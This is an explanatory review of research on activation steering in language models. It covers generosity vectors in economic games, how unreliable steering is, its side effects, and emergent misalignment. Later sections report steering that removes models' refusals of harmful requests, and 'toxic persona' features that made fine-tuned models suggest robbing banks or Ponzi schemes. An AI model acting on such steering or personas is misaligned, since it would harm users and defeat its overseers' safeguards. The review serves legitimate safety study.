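In a hypothetical layer with only two numbers, two generous prompts produce the activations (3, 2) and (5, 0), which average (4, 1). Two selfish prompts produce (0, 3) and (2, 1), which average (1, 2). The steering vector is the difference between these averages, (3, −1). If a neutral prompt produces (2, 3), steering with α = 1 changes this to (5, 2), α = 0.5 to (3.5, 2.5), and α = −1 to (−1, 4).

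Real layers have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The later layers compute the answer from the altered numbers. Their response isn't strictly proportional to α, so doubling α may not double the gift. A very large α can also produce activations unlike any that occurred in training. Researchers usually steer a layer somewhere in the middle, because the first layers mostly process the words of the prompt and the last ones turn a nearly finished answer into output.

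### From the dictator game to the trust game

Zhang and colleagues built their vector from the dictator game, in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already gave away 46.4% of its money without steering. They used two prompts that differed in one word. The model gave 49.1% when the prompt called it generous and 22.1% when the prompt called it selfish. Most of this gap comes from the selfish prompt, which lowered giving by 24 points from the baseline, while the generous prompt raised it by less than 3. A vector built from this contrast may therefore have more to do with avoiding selfishness than with extra generosity.

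The researchers used sparse autoencoders to break the difference in activations into features, and kept only features that pointed the same way in the original pair of prompts and in eight variations. The variations changed the sum of money, the phrasing, or the adjectives (for example, "prosocial" and "egoistic"). The researchers then selected the 2,048 remaining features that contributed most, about one in 4,000 of all the features in the autoencoders.

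To test whether such features cause generous answers or merely accompany them, Zhang and colleagues ran the generous prompt but replaced the selected features' activity with the values from the selfish prompt. Average giving fell from 49.1% to 30.5%, more than two-thirds of the way to the selfish level. A subset of 655 features accounted for nearly all of the drop. The researchers had sorted this subset into 327 features that were relatively more active on questions that call for quick associations and 328 that were relatively more active on questions that need step-by-step reasoning. Overwriting the quick-association features lowered giving by 1.0 percentage points, overwriting the reasoning features lowered it by 10.3, and overwriting both lowered it by 18.8. Because the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate ones, the features must partly depend on one another. So although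 a researcher can adjust a steering vector with a single setting, this one changes hundreds of features across many layers.

To make the steering vector for each layer, the researchers multiplied each feature's direction by the difference in its activity between the two prompts, then added up the results. In the neutral dictator game, positive steering concentrated the model's answers on an even split, and negative steering moved them towards zero.

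The same vector also changed the model's choices in other games. In the trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its $100 without steering, 43.2% with α = 1 and 2.8% with α = −1. Positive steering also led to more prosocial choices in the public goods game, where each player decides how much to put into a pot that benefits everyone, and in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the proposed split and leave both with nothing.

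This transfer between games is the most impressive part of the study. The vector came from a game in which the other player can't send anything back, yet it more than doubled investment in a game that depends on what the other player sends back. But each of the additional games had only one wording. The researchers asked for a bare integer and averaged the numbers among the model's ten most likely next outputs, weighted by their probabilities. This avoids the randomness of sampling individual answers, but it doesn't measure how much the result would change with a different description of the game.

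### Is the effect specific to generosity?

A vector could raise investment by pushing the model towards larger numbers. Zhang and colleagues tested for this with three reasoning questions that also have integer answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball, so the ball costs $1. Steering barely changed the answers.

That rules out a crude effect on all numbers, but the vector could still favour "half" when a question has no single correct answer. Such a vector would pass the test, because each reasoning question has one correct answer, and still raise transfers in most of the games, where the number is open. Some of the features do promote words such as "half", "split", "50" and "zero". When the researchers overwrote features associated with strategies such as giving half or nothing, giving changed substantially. Overwriting features associated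 with emotions, such as those promoting "sorry" or "happy", had almost no effect.

Two altered dictator games could help separate fairness from a preference for the number 50. In one, the recipient gets only a quarter of each dollar the model gives up, so equal payoffs require giving up $80. In the other, the recipient gets four times as much as the model gives up, so equal payoffs require only $20. A vector for fairness should move answers towards $80 in the first game and $20 in the second, while a vector for "half" should move both towards $50. Zhang and colleagues report more prosocial choices in both versions, but that result alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

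They also tried the vector on two decisions that affect nobody else. In the risk task, the model divides $100 between cash and an asset that is equally likely to double in value or become worthless. In the time task, it divides $100 between money today and an investment that pays 10% more after a year. The researchers show the results as curves, without averages, and call them consistent with evidence that people's preferences in different economic domains are correlated. This implies that the vector changed these decisions too. If so, it affects more than generosity, whereas in the 2005 risk experiment oxytocin made no difference once chance replaced the trustee.

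The 2005 risk experiment is the more informative check because it offered the same odds as the trust game. Llama's lottery pays back, on average, exactly what the model puts in, whereas money in the trust game triples before the other player decides what to return. Even a large change in how much Llama puts into the lottery would not show how much of the rise from 16.4% to 43.2% came from a greater willingness to take risks.

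Some evidence suggests that risk and generosity are mostly separate inside language models. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen built a vector from prompts that called for cautious or daring choices. Steering with it changed the models' patience and their choices between lotteries, but had only a weak effect on giving in the dictator game, and that effect varied by model. An appetite for risk is therefore unlikely to be the main source of generosity in that game. It could still contribute to investment in the trust game, where sending money is risky.

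*Social Priors* used a much closer equivalent of the 2005 control, but on models changed by training instead of steering. Each model saw a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the other side had returned very little, and was told either that a person would decide the next return or that a random device with the same record would. The model trained on descriptions of antisocial AI users sent $0.08 out of $10 to the person and $7.19 to the device. The model trained on descriptions of prosocial users sent $4.30 to the person and $5.40 to the device. A general dislike of risk can't explain the antisocial model's large gap between person and device, so the training must have affected how it treats people in particular. Zhang and colleagues could have tested their vector for the same effect by having the steered model play against a device.

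### Sounding generous and acting generously

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered a different small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, with vectors built from moral dilemmas instead of games. Another language model wrote 50 dilemmas on topics such as charity, volunteering and helping colleagues. Qwen answered each one under five instructions that favoured altruism and five that favoured self-interest, and a third model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated the altruism of every answer from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the self-interested one scored less than 50. They averaged the activations over each answer, took the mean difference between the altruistic and self-interested answers, and added it at layer 20 of 28, with strengths from −5 to 5.

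In the dictator game, Qwen gave $15 out of $100 without steering and $55 at a strength of 3. That is more than an even split, so a preference for "half" can't fully explain the increase. Offers also rose in the ultimatum game and in an "apology game", where the model has cost the other player $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation. The vector was built without any of these games, so it must capture something that moral advice and decisions about money have in common.

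Negative steering made Qwen slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but beyond that its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one scale. They had already noticed that Qwen's answers and activations without any instruction closely resembled those under the selfish instructions, so the model may have started near the selfish end of a vector that ran from selfish to altruistic. *MetaSteer* (2026), a study of a newer steering method, treats prosocial, self-interested and antisocial behaviour as three separate targets, which makes sense if one isn't simply the negative of another.

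Another possible explanation is that strong steering in either direction disrupts the model. At the extremes, Qwen's answers became less varied and less coherent, its reasons sometimes didn't match its choices, and it occasionally switched between English and Chinese. A higher offer then may not reflect any disposition, so Sun and Zhang based most of their analysis on strengths between −3 and 3.

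Steering also changed how Qwen justified its choices. In the dictator game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer at a strength of −3, 0.2 times without steering, and 0.02 times at 3. The word "kind" rose from 0.02 times per answer without steering to 1.1 times at 3. These changes went in the same direction as the amounts Qwen gave, but not always to the same extent. In the apology game, raising the strength from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating that GPT-4.1-mini gave the answers, while the compensation rose by only half.

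Sun and Zhang built a vector for forgiveness in the same way, defining forgiveness as giving second chances and being willing to restore trust after someone has broken it. They tested it in eight scenarios, including two trust games with a partner who had previously returned nothing. As they increased the vector's strength, Qwen's answers received higher ratings for forgiveness, but it sent the partner less money. Its choices also became less forgiving in a game where it could pay to punish someone who had taken too much, and in another where it chose between partners with good and bad records.

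The trust-game answers show how this happened. When strongly steered, Qwen wrote about rebuilding confidence and recommended a modest transfer of around $30 as a careful first step. Without steering, it was more likely to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and mention how much it could gain by investing. A developer who relied on the ratings would believe that the vector had made the model more willing to trust a partner again, when it had made the model invest less. One could argue, though, that cautious rebuilding is a sensible kind of forgiveness and that the amount sent is a poor measure of it.

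Another weakness of the ratings is that GPT-4.1-mini both helped select the answers from which the researchers built the vectors and rated the steered answers. Any error in how it identifies altruistic-sounding answers could affect both steps, as Sun and Zhang acknowledge. The amounts of money are safer evidence because they don't depend on a judgement of tone.

### Caring about others and expecting more from them

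Sun and Zhang also tested whether Qwen separates caring about the other player from expecting more back. They built more vectors from answers that were optimistic or pessimistic about other people's altruism and forgiveness. Then they reversed the games, so Qwen had to predict how much the other player would give it, or whether that player would forgive it.

The expectation vectors changed these predictions more than the original vectors did, and more consistently in the intended direction. So the model's tendency to be altruistic and its predictions of others' altruism seem partly distinct. In principle, a developer could make an agent more generous without making it easier for others to cheat.

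Sun and Zhang report the effect of the expectation vectors on the model's predictions but not on how much it invests, so it is unclear how much more the model would invest if it were more optimistic. In *Social Priors*, the larger models could invest different amounts even when their expectations were similar. After ten exchanges in which an AI user had repaid generously, the models with prosocial and antisocial training both expected to get back about $15 if they sent $10, but the prosocial models sent about $8.60 and the antisocial ones only $3.70.

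### What baseline is the vector changing?

Before steering, Llama gave away about three times as much as Qwen in the dictator game. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider range among ten openly available models. Most offered close to half, but Gemma 3 consistently offered nothing.

The wording of the task can matter as much as the choice of model. When Cook and colleagues asked Mistral Small 3.1 to advise the player who divides the money, it recommended giving away about 1%. When they described the same game in the third person and asked the model to play that role itself, it gave about 44%. That difference of roughly 43 percentage points is larger than the 27-point rise that the steering vector produced in Llama's trust game. The effect of steering is still real, but a result found with one wording may not hold with another.

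Reasoning also changes the baseline. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each model played each game 100 times. In the public goods game, each of four players either kept 100 points or put them into a pot, which was doubled and split equally among all four.

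| Models (ordinary / reasoning) | Dictator giving, ordinary | Dictator giving, reasoning | Contributed to public good, ordinary | Contributed to public good, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 49.6% | 42.0% | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 47.3% | 29.7% | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 48.8% | 27.6% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 41.0% | 32.1% | 99% | 93% |

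The reasoning models were less generous in every family, although the size of the drop varied widely. Most of these pairs are different models, which may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also tested GPT-4o alone by making it write out its reasoning before choosing. It contributed 96% of the time with no extra steps and 33% of the time with fifteen. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Even among these, Claude's contributions fell only slightly in the public goods game, which shows that reasoning doesn't always make a model uncooperative.

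This matters for steering because Zhang and colleagues told Llama to output only a number. Their vector changed the model's immediate answer, and immediate answers were the most generous in these comparisons. Sun and Zhang also asked for a short justification, but no extended reasoning. In a model that reasons for several pages, a generosity vector might influence every step and have a larger effect, or the reasoning might lead back to the selfish choice. We can't tell from either experiment which is more likely.

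Cook and colleagues provide some evidence that steering works less well on more complicated tasks. They used steering vectors, which they call control vectors, to make models more self-interested. This worked reliably when the models only had to divide a sum of money. It was less effective in a job search, where the model has to accept or reject offers as they arrive, and where the models' preferences were less consistent even before steering.

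### Tests on larger models

Llama and Qwen are small models, with about 8 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and few researchers have steered larger ones in economic games. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) counted only two earlier studies that had steered models of any size in such games. One was by Sun and Zhang. In the other, *Steering Prosocial AI Agents*, vectors for demographic characteristics changed how much a model gave in the dictator game, so a vector that raises giving does not necessarily represent generosity.

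Larger models may also respond differently. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* reports that models split cleanly by size in how far they depart from the self-interested choice in the prisoner's dilemma. It traces the tendency to cooperate to a direction spread through the network. Disabling selected attention heads, the components that move information between words, did not remove that tendency.

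Steering has had mixed results in Qwen3-32B, a model more than four times the size of the one Sun and Zhang used. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* reports that vectors built from examples of short-term and long-term choices caused large shifts in both directions. Simple steering can therefore still change an economic preference in a model of this size.

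In *Social Priors*, however, steering versions of the same model barely changed how much they transferred in the trust game. A direction that combined many character roles and traits changed transfers by at most $0.09 out of $10, and moderate steering along a direction for negative emotions changed them by at most $0.13. Stronger steering along the emotion direction changed transfers more. The researchers chose these directions to test whether a shift in character or emotion could explain the effects of their training, not to increase giving. The small effects are therefore evidence against those directions at those strengths, and a vector built for generosity might do better.

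## How reliable is steering, and what else does it change?

Steering made two small models hand over more money on average, but average generosity scores don't show whether a vector works on every prompt or how it affects a model's tone, honesty or willingness to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have studied both questions, mostly with vectors for other traits, and found that a vector with a good average effect often fails or backfires on individual prompts and usually changes behaviours nobody meant to change.

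### The same vector can have opposite effects

Most early work on steering reported averages over many prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined prompts individually. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 sets of two-choice questions, most of them about personality or attitudes that matter for AI safety. One set tests for short-sightedness, for example by offering $10 now or $100 in a week. For each question, they recorded how strongly the model favoured the answer that shows the trait, and how this preference changed as they raised the vector's strength from −1.5 to 1.5.

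If a steering vector works, the model's preference for the target behavior should rise steadily as the vector's strength increases. In every dataset, the preference rose for some questions and fell for others, and in several datasets it fell for almost half of the questions.

The answer format was partly responsible. Tan and colleagues had randomised which answer was labelled A and which B so that the vectors would not simply encode a letter. Some vectors still worked better when the answer showing the trait was B, and others when it was A or "Yes". In some datasets this bias explained much of the variation between questions, which suggests that those vectors partly captured how the model answers multiple-choice questions.

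The researchers also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. The vectors usually still worked, though less well on average. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the new instructions. This is awkward for developers, who most need steering when a model doesn't already behave as they want.

### Why one straight direction can fit a behaviour badly

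Braun tried to explain these failures using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind. Braun built each vector from 250 questions, tested it on 500 others and, like Tan and colleagues, measured the strength of the model's preference, which can shift without changing its answer. The preference shifted the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% in the most reliable dataset to 50% in the least reliable. A direction unrelated to the behaviour would also shift the preference the wrong way on about half of the questions, so the worst vectors may be closer to useless than to reversed.

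This happens because the steering vector is an average. Each training question gives one difference between the activations for its two answers, and the average represents these differences well only if they point in similar directions.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and two training questions about one behaviour give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average, (3, 0), is close to both. For another behaviour, the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3). These are as long as the first pair, but they mostly cancel out, so their average is only (1, 0). Adding this vector moves every activation slightly to the right, although one question needed a large move up and the other a large move down. If a new question needed a shift of (−1, 3), the vector would move its activation the wrong way. Making the vector stronger doesn't help, because this also increases the error.

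Braun measured this agreement with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the example, the average similarity between the differences and their vector is 0.95 for the first behaviour and 0.32 for the second. Among the 36 datasets, those with greater agreement tended to have larger effects and fewer reversals. Cancellation also left the steering vector shorter than a typical difference, which was about twice as long as the vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones.

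Braun's second predictor is how well the two kinds of answer separate along the vector's direction. This is measured as the distance between their average positions divided by their typical spread. If the averages are 2 units apart and the spread is 0.5, the result is 4 and the two groups hardly overlap. If the spread is 2, the result is 1 and they overlap heavily. It is then hard to infer the behaviour from an activation's position along that direction, so changing the position may not change the behaviour. Better separation also predicted larger effects and fewer reversals.

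Both predictors are useful because a developer can calculate them before steering the model. But the correlations come from one model released in 2023, and Braun acknowledges that they don't prove a cause. Braun's preferred explanation is that the model represents some behaviours in a way no single direction can capture.

### Would better training examples help?

Braun tried seven types of training prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and the answer itself. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, with similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but they performed about equally well. With each type of prompt, between 29% and 43% of the test questions moved the wrong way. Braun concluded that the problem lies mainly in how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training data won't solve it.

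*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. The researchers steered three newer models towards 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry or refusing requests, and counted a success only if the text showed the target and was still readable. Vectors built from the model's state just before it began to answer succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with 20% for vectors built by averaging over finished answers without the prompts. Ye and colleagues suggest that a good vector captures what the model is about to do, and that text already showing the behaviour is a poorer source.

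Braun tested preferences between two fixed answers at one layer, while Ye and colleagues scored free text and searched for the best layer and strength each time. So the choice of training activations can matter a great deal, but nobody has shown that a better choice would remove the reversals.

Some traits are also harder to steer than others. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 features of writing style in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B, the two models that other researchers had steered towards altruism. Bullet points and a formal tone were among the easiest in both models, and rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. Many vectors were less effective on summaries and emails than on short questions, though the vector for a tweet-like style worked better. The researchers scored the summaries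 and emails with a different method, which may explain some of the change.

The researchers then combined up to four steering vectors. Each trait became weaker as they added more vectors, and with every method of combining them, stronger traits came with less coherent text. If this also holds for moral traits, a developer could not make a model generous, honest and fair just by adding three vectors.

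### How steering one behaviour changes others

Even a vector that works on every prompt can have side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured them for 67 behaviours, ranging from being concise to detecting harmful intent, in three models. They built a vector for each behaviour and kept those that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted, which left 52 vectors in Gemma-3-4B, 52 in Gemma-3-12B and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B.

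They recorded the results in a cross-effect matrix, a table with a row for each behaviour they steered and a column for each behaviour they measured. To fill in a row, they first found the range of steering strengths at which the model still wrote normal text. They then gave it 96 prompts, including coding problems, angry customers and borderline-harmful requests. They ran each prompt four times at each of five strengths, and another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

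For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores. The slope shows how much behaviour *j* changes per unit of steering strength when they steer behaviour *i*. They averaged the slopes over the 96 prompts to get the matrix entry *M*<sub>ij</sub>, then multiplied this by the width of the strength range to get the total change. For example, if a score rises by 0.1 per unit over a range of 4 units, the total change is 0.4 points.

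Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a statistically significant effect, depending on the model, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour steered. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, and the largest in Gemma-3-4B were more than one point. Steering that model towards taking initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering it towards detecting harmful intent affected 9.

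Ong and colleagues tested more than 3,000 pairs per model and corrected for that number. They also rebuilt the matrix from two separate halves of the prompts and got similar results. Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects don't come just from disturbing the model.

A greater weakness is that a language model did the scoring. A second model largely agreed with it, but human raters who did not know how the answers were produced matched the first model's ordering on only four of fifteen main behaviours. The side effects are real changes in the text, but people might not always describe them as the scoring model did.

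### Why similar vectors can have different side effects

The similarity between steering vectors only weakly predicts side effects. In principle, if the vector for concision points in nearly the same direction as the one for rudeness, steering towards one should increase the other. Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%.

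One reason vector similarity can mispredict side effects is that these effects can depend on which behaviour the researcher steers. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. The similarity between two vectors is the same in either order, so for these pairs it gives the same prediction both ways and must get one sign wrong.

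This can't be the whole explanation, because most of these pairs had matching signs. Similarity also compares the vectors only where the researcher adds them, so it doesn't account for later layers, which may amplify a small change or cancel it. The best direction for producing a behaviour also may not be the best one for detecting it.

Ong and colleagues therefore built a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently. From 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary, unsteered answers per model, they learned a map *W*, which predicts the activations a few layers later, and a detector *r*<sub>j</sub> for each behaviour. To forecast how steering behaviour *i* will affect behaviour *j*, they pass the steering vector *v*<sub>i</sub> through the map and measure how far the result points along the detector:

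*M̂*<sub>ij</sub> = (*Wv*<sub>i</sub>) · *r*<sub>j</sub>

The method generally gives a different prediction when the two behaviours are swapped, as it should. Among the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, it correctly forecast whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less good at forecasting the size of an effect. Knowing which behaviours are easily disturbed by other vectors gave better forecasts of size, but finding this out requires a lot of steering first.

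The side effects also follow a pattern. About 64% of the variation in the matrix lies along a single dimension, from terse answers to elaborate ones with more initiative and explanation. Someone who steers a model towards helpfulness and gets longer, more eager answers has probably moved it along this dimension. Developers can therefore partly anticipate side effects. But the forecasts get the direction wrong in a quarter of the flagged cases, so they are better for choosing what to test than for deciding that a vector is safe.

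A common safety check is to compare a new steering vector with the direction for refusing requests, and treat low similarity as a sign that steering won't weaken refusals. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this similarity and the actual effect on refusals.

### Flattery, morality and politics

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) studied side effects more directly relevant to a model's values. They used five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to reduce false statements, reduce social bias or stop the models from refusing harmful requests. They tested the models on 18 datasets. To summarise the side effects, they squared each unintended change, averaged the squares and took the square root, so that increases and decreases could not cancel out.

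The largest side effects were on social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations, and on normative judgment, which covers everyday moral questions and political views. These changed by an average of more than 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. Reasoning ability changed by less than 2%, so a developer who tested only reasoning would have missed the larger changes.

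Some individual changes were much larger. Performance on social behaviours worsened by up to 76%, and removing refusals lowered scores on everyday morality by up to 26%. Steering against false statements moved political views up to 25% to the right in some cases and 28% to the left in others. Gemma and Llama moved in opposite directions, so results from one would have been a misleading guide to the other.

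Many of the worst effects on social behaviour came from deliberately removing a model's refusals, so they are not a fair guide to steering for good ends. Siu and colleagues did not test strengthening refusals, since doing so this way makes models refuse everything, and they did not try to make models more generous. Zhang and colleagues did, but they checked few behaviours outside their games, so their altruism vector may have changed the models' flattery or moral judgment without anyone noticing.

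### Steering only when it is needed

One response is to apply the vector only in contexts that need it. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes the best-known method, conditional activation steering, or CAST. It uses a behaviour vector *v* for the desired change and a condition vector *c* for the context that should trigger it. If the cosine similarity between the model's current activations *h* and *c* exceeds a threshold, the method adds α*v* to the activations as usual. Otherwise it leaves them unchanged.

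*GAPS* (2026) switches steering on or off separately for each number in the activations. It changes a number only if that number distinguishes the wanted behaviour from the unwanted one and its current value looks more typical of the unwanted behaviour. Activation capping, a method for keeping a model in its usual character, also intervenes only in some states.

Siu and colleagues compared conditional steering with two alternatives. The first, their standard method, rejected any vector that changed the model's responses to ordinary instructions too much. The second dropped this filter, which made steering stronger but often more than doubled the side effects. Conditional steering, also without the filter, removed refusals as effectively as the second method, with side effects close to those of the standard method.

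The method worked poorly on bias. Questions about bias looked too much like the ordinary prompts the researchers had used to set the threshold, so the vector often switched on when it shouldn't have. The method also failed to prevent some serious side effects. When the researchers used it to stop Llama from contradicting the text it was given, the model became more biased, did worse on moral questions and complied with some harmful requests.

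A condition for when to apply steering may be harder to define for generosity than for harmful requests. Deciding who needs help, and how much, is a large part of being generous. Detecting when generosity is called for would therefore already require much of the moral judgment that the vector was supposed to supply.

### Would it be better just to ask?

The simplest alternative to steering is to tell the model what to do. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares prompting with steering on language, sentiment and personality in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each answer received a score from 0 to 4 that combined how well it showed the target, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluently it read. In Gemma-2-9B, a prompt with three examples scored 3.12 on average. A steering vector trained for the target scored 2.56, and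 one computed as a simple difference of averages scored 1.98.

Most of the gap came from very specific targets. The simple vector and the prompt with examples both scored 3.10 on broad personality traits such as autonomy, but on particular expressions such as "self-authored", the prompt scored 3.47 and the simple vector 0.05. These results are more encouraging for prosocial steering than the averages, because generosity is also a broad trait. But a developer who wants a model to keep a particular promise, or to give only under certain conditions, needs more precision than a simple vector seems to offer.

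*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) made a broader comparison of 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples), on two Gemma-2 models. It measured side effects on language quality, ability and safety. No steering method produced a stronger effect than the best prompting method without causing more side effects.

The table shows some of their results for the smaller model. The gains and losses are on scales from 0 to 2. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added parameters. A-PSR is a learned form of steering that adjusts its strength for each word or part of a word. Heyman and Vandeputte introduced it in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), where they trained it to imitate what a prompt does to a model's activations.

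| Method | Gain in target concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Simple difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

A-PSR had the strongest effect, but its answers also strayed further from the question than those from prompting or LoRA. The simple vector added the concept only weakly, and relevance fell by nearly as much as the concept's presence rose. In Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, its effect on the concept was about the same, but the loss of relevance more than doubled. A developer who tested it only in English could therefore correctly conclude that it worked but greatly underestimate the loss of relevance in other languages.

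These concepts came from a list of features inside the model, and many have nothing to do with character. Forcing an unrelated subject into an answer will make it less relevant, so a vector for kindness might reduce relevance less. Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved other abilities slightly, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement.

Steering still has advantages that these comparisons don't fully capture. A developer can adjust its strength continuously, which is hard to do with a prompt. Subbiah and colleagues point out that models can lose track of a prompt in a long conversation, and that users can write prompts that push a model into harmful behaviour. A steering vector acts throughout the answer, whatever the user has written. But *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) identifies sensitivity to steering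 strength as a critical drawback of these methods.

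## Can a persona feature give a model good values?

Vectors built for one trait often change other behaviours by accident. A developer who uses a persona feature to strengthen a good character or weaken a bad one wants many behaviours to change together. The best evidence that this is possible comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with answers that were correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong.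 They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on these answers and tested each copy on 44 other prompts. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

Training on wrong answers in any of the fields made the model broadly malicious, while training on correct answers did not. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle mistakes did slightly more damage than obvious ones.

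### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang and colleagues suspected that the training had strengthened something the model already contained. To look for it, they trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations at its middle layer, which gave them 2.1 million features. They then narrowed these down in four steps:

1. They ran the original model and the misaligned copies on the 44 prompts and recorded how active each feature was.
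2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had risen, averaged over nine misaligned copies, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered with each of these features, looking for ones that made the original model misbehave when added and made the misaligned copies behave when subtracted. They limited the strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. Ten features stood out.
4. They read the texts on which each of the ten was most active, to work out what it represented.

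The most powerful feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It also responded to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, especially those telling the model to play a character. When the researchers added the feature to ordinary GPT-4o, the model answered like a comic-book villain. Subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed their misbehaviour. Its activity alone separated every misaligned model they examined from every well-behaved one.

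Their explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, some of them bad. If developers later train it on bad advice, they strengthen a character who would give such advice, because playing that character makes the model more likely to produce those answers. The model then acquires the character's other vices too. Some reasoning models that the researchers had rewarded for bad answers mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

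The toxic persona feature changed behaviour in both directions and across many subjects, which is stronger evidence than most steering studies offer. It still doesn't show that one feature controls all of a model's morality. Six of the other nine features related to sarcasm or mockery, and they had different effects. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did cause errors. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models.

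The feature may be more useful as a warning sign. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the feature's activity rose with only 5% bad examples, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misbehaviour appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The researchers note that this was an easy case because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had fine-tuned the model only briefly.

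### Repairing the model without the feature

Ordinary training also repaired the model, and it needed very little data. The researchers took the copy trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The researchers give different figures for the number of examples needed, including 120, 200 and "a few hundred". Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, worked nearly as well and left 0.5% of answers misaligned.

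So good behaviour can spread from a narrow set of examples, just as bad behaviour can. But GPT-4o had behaved well before the researchers trained it to write insecure code, so a few good examples may only have restored its earlier character. The repair was also incomplete. The model retrained on health advice stopped acting like a villain, but it was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

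### Where the villains come from

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search on four openly available models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and compared it with a copy trained on harmless advice in the same field. From the features that had changed most, they picked 126 that looked relevant, and 25 of these made a well-behaved model misbehave when used for steering. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the strongest feature reached only 16%. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect in the three models where the researchers tried them.

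Subtracting a feature had less predictable effects than adding it. Subtracting one feature in Gemma 2 9B, associated with megalomaniacal declarations, reduced misaligned answers to about 1% in all three fields. But the features best at causing misbehaviour in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably stop it when subtracted. Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtraction works best when the feature matches whatever is driving the misbehaviour.

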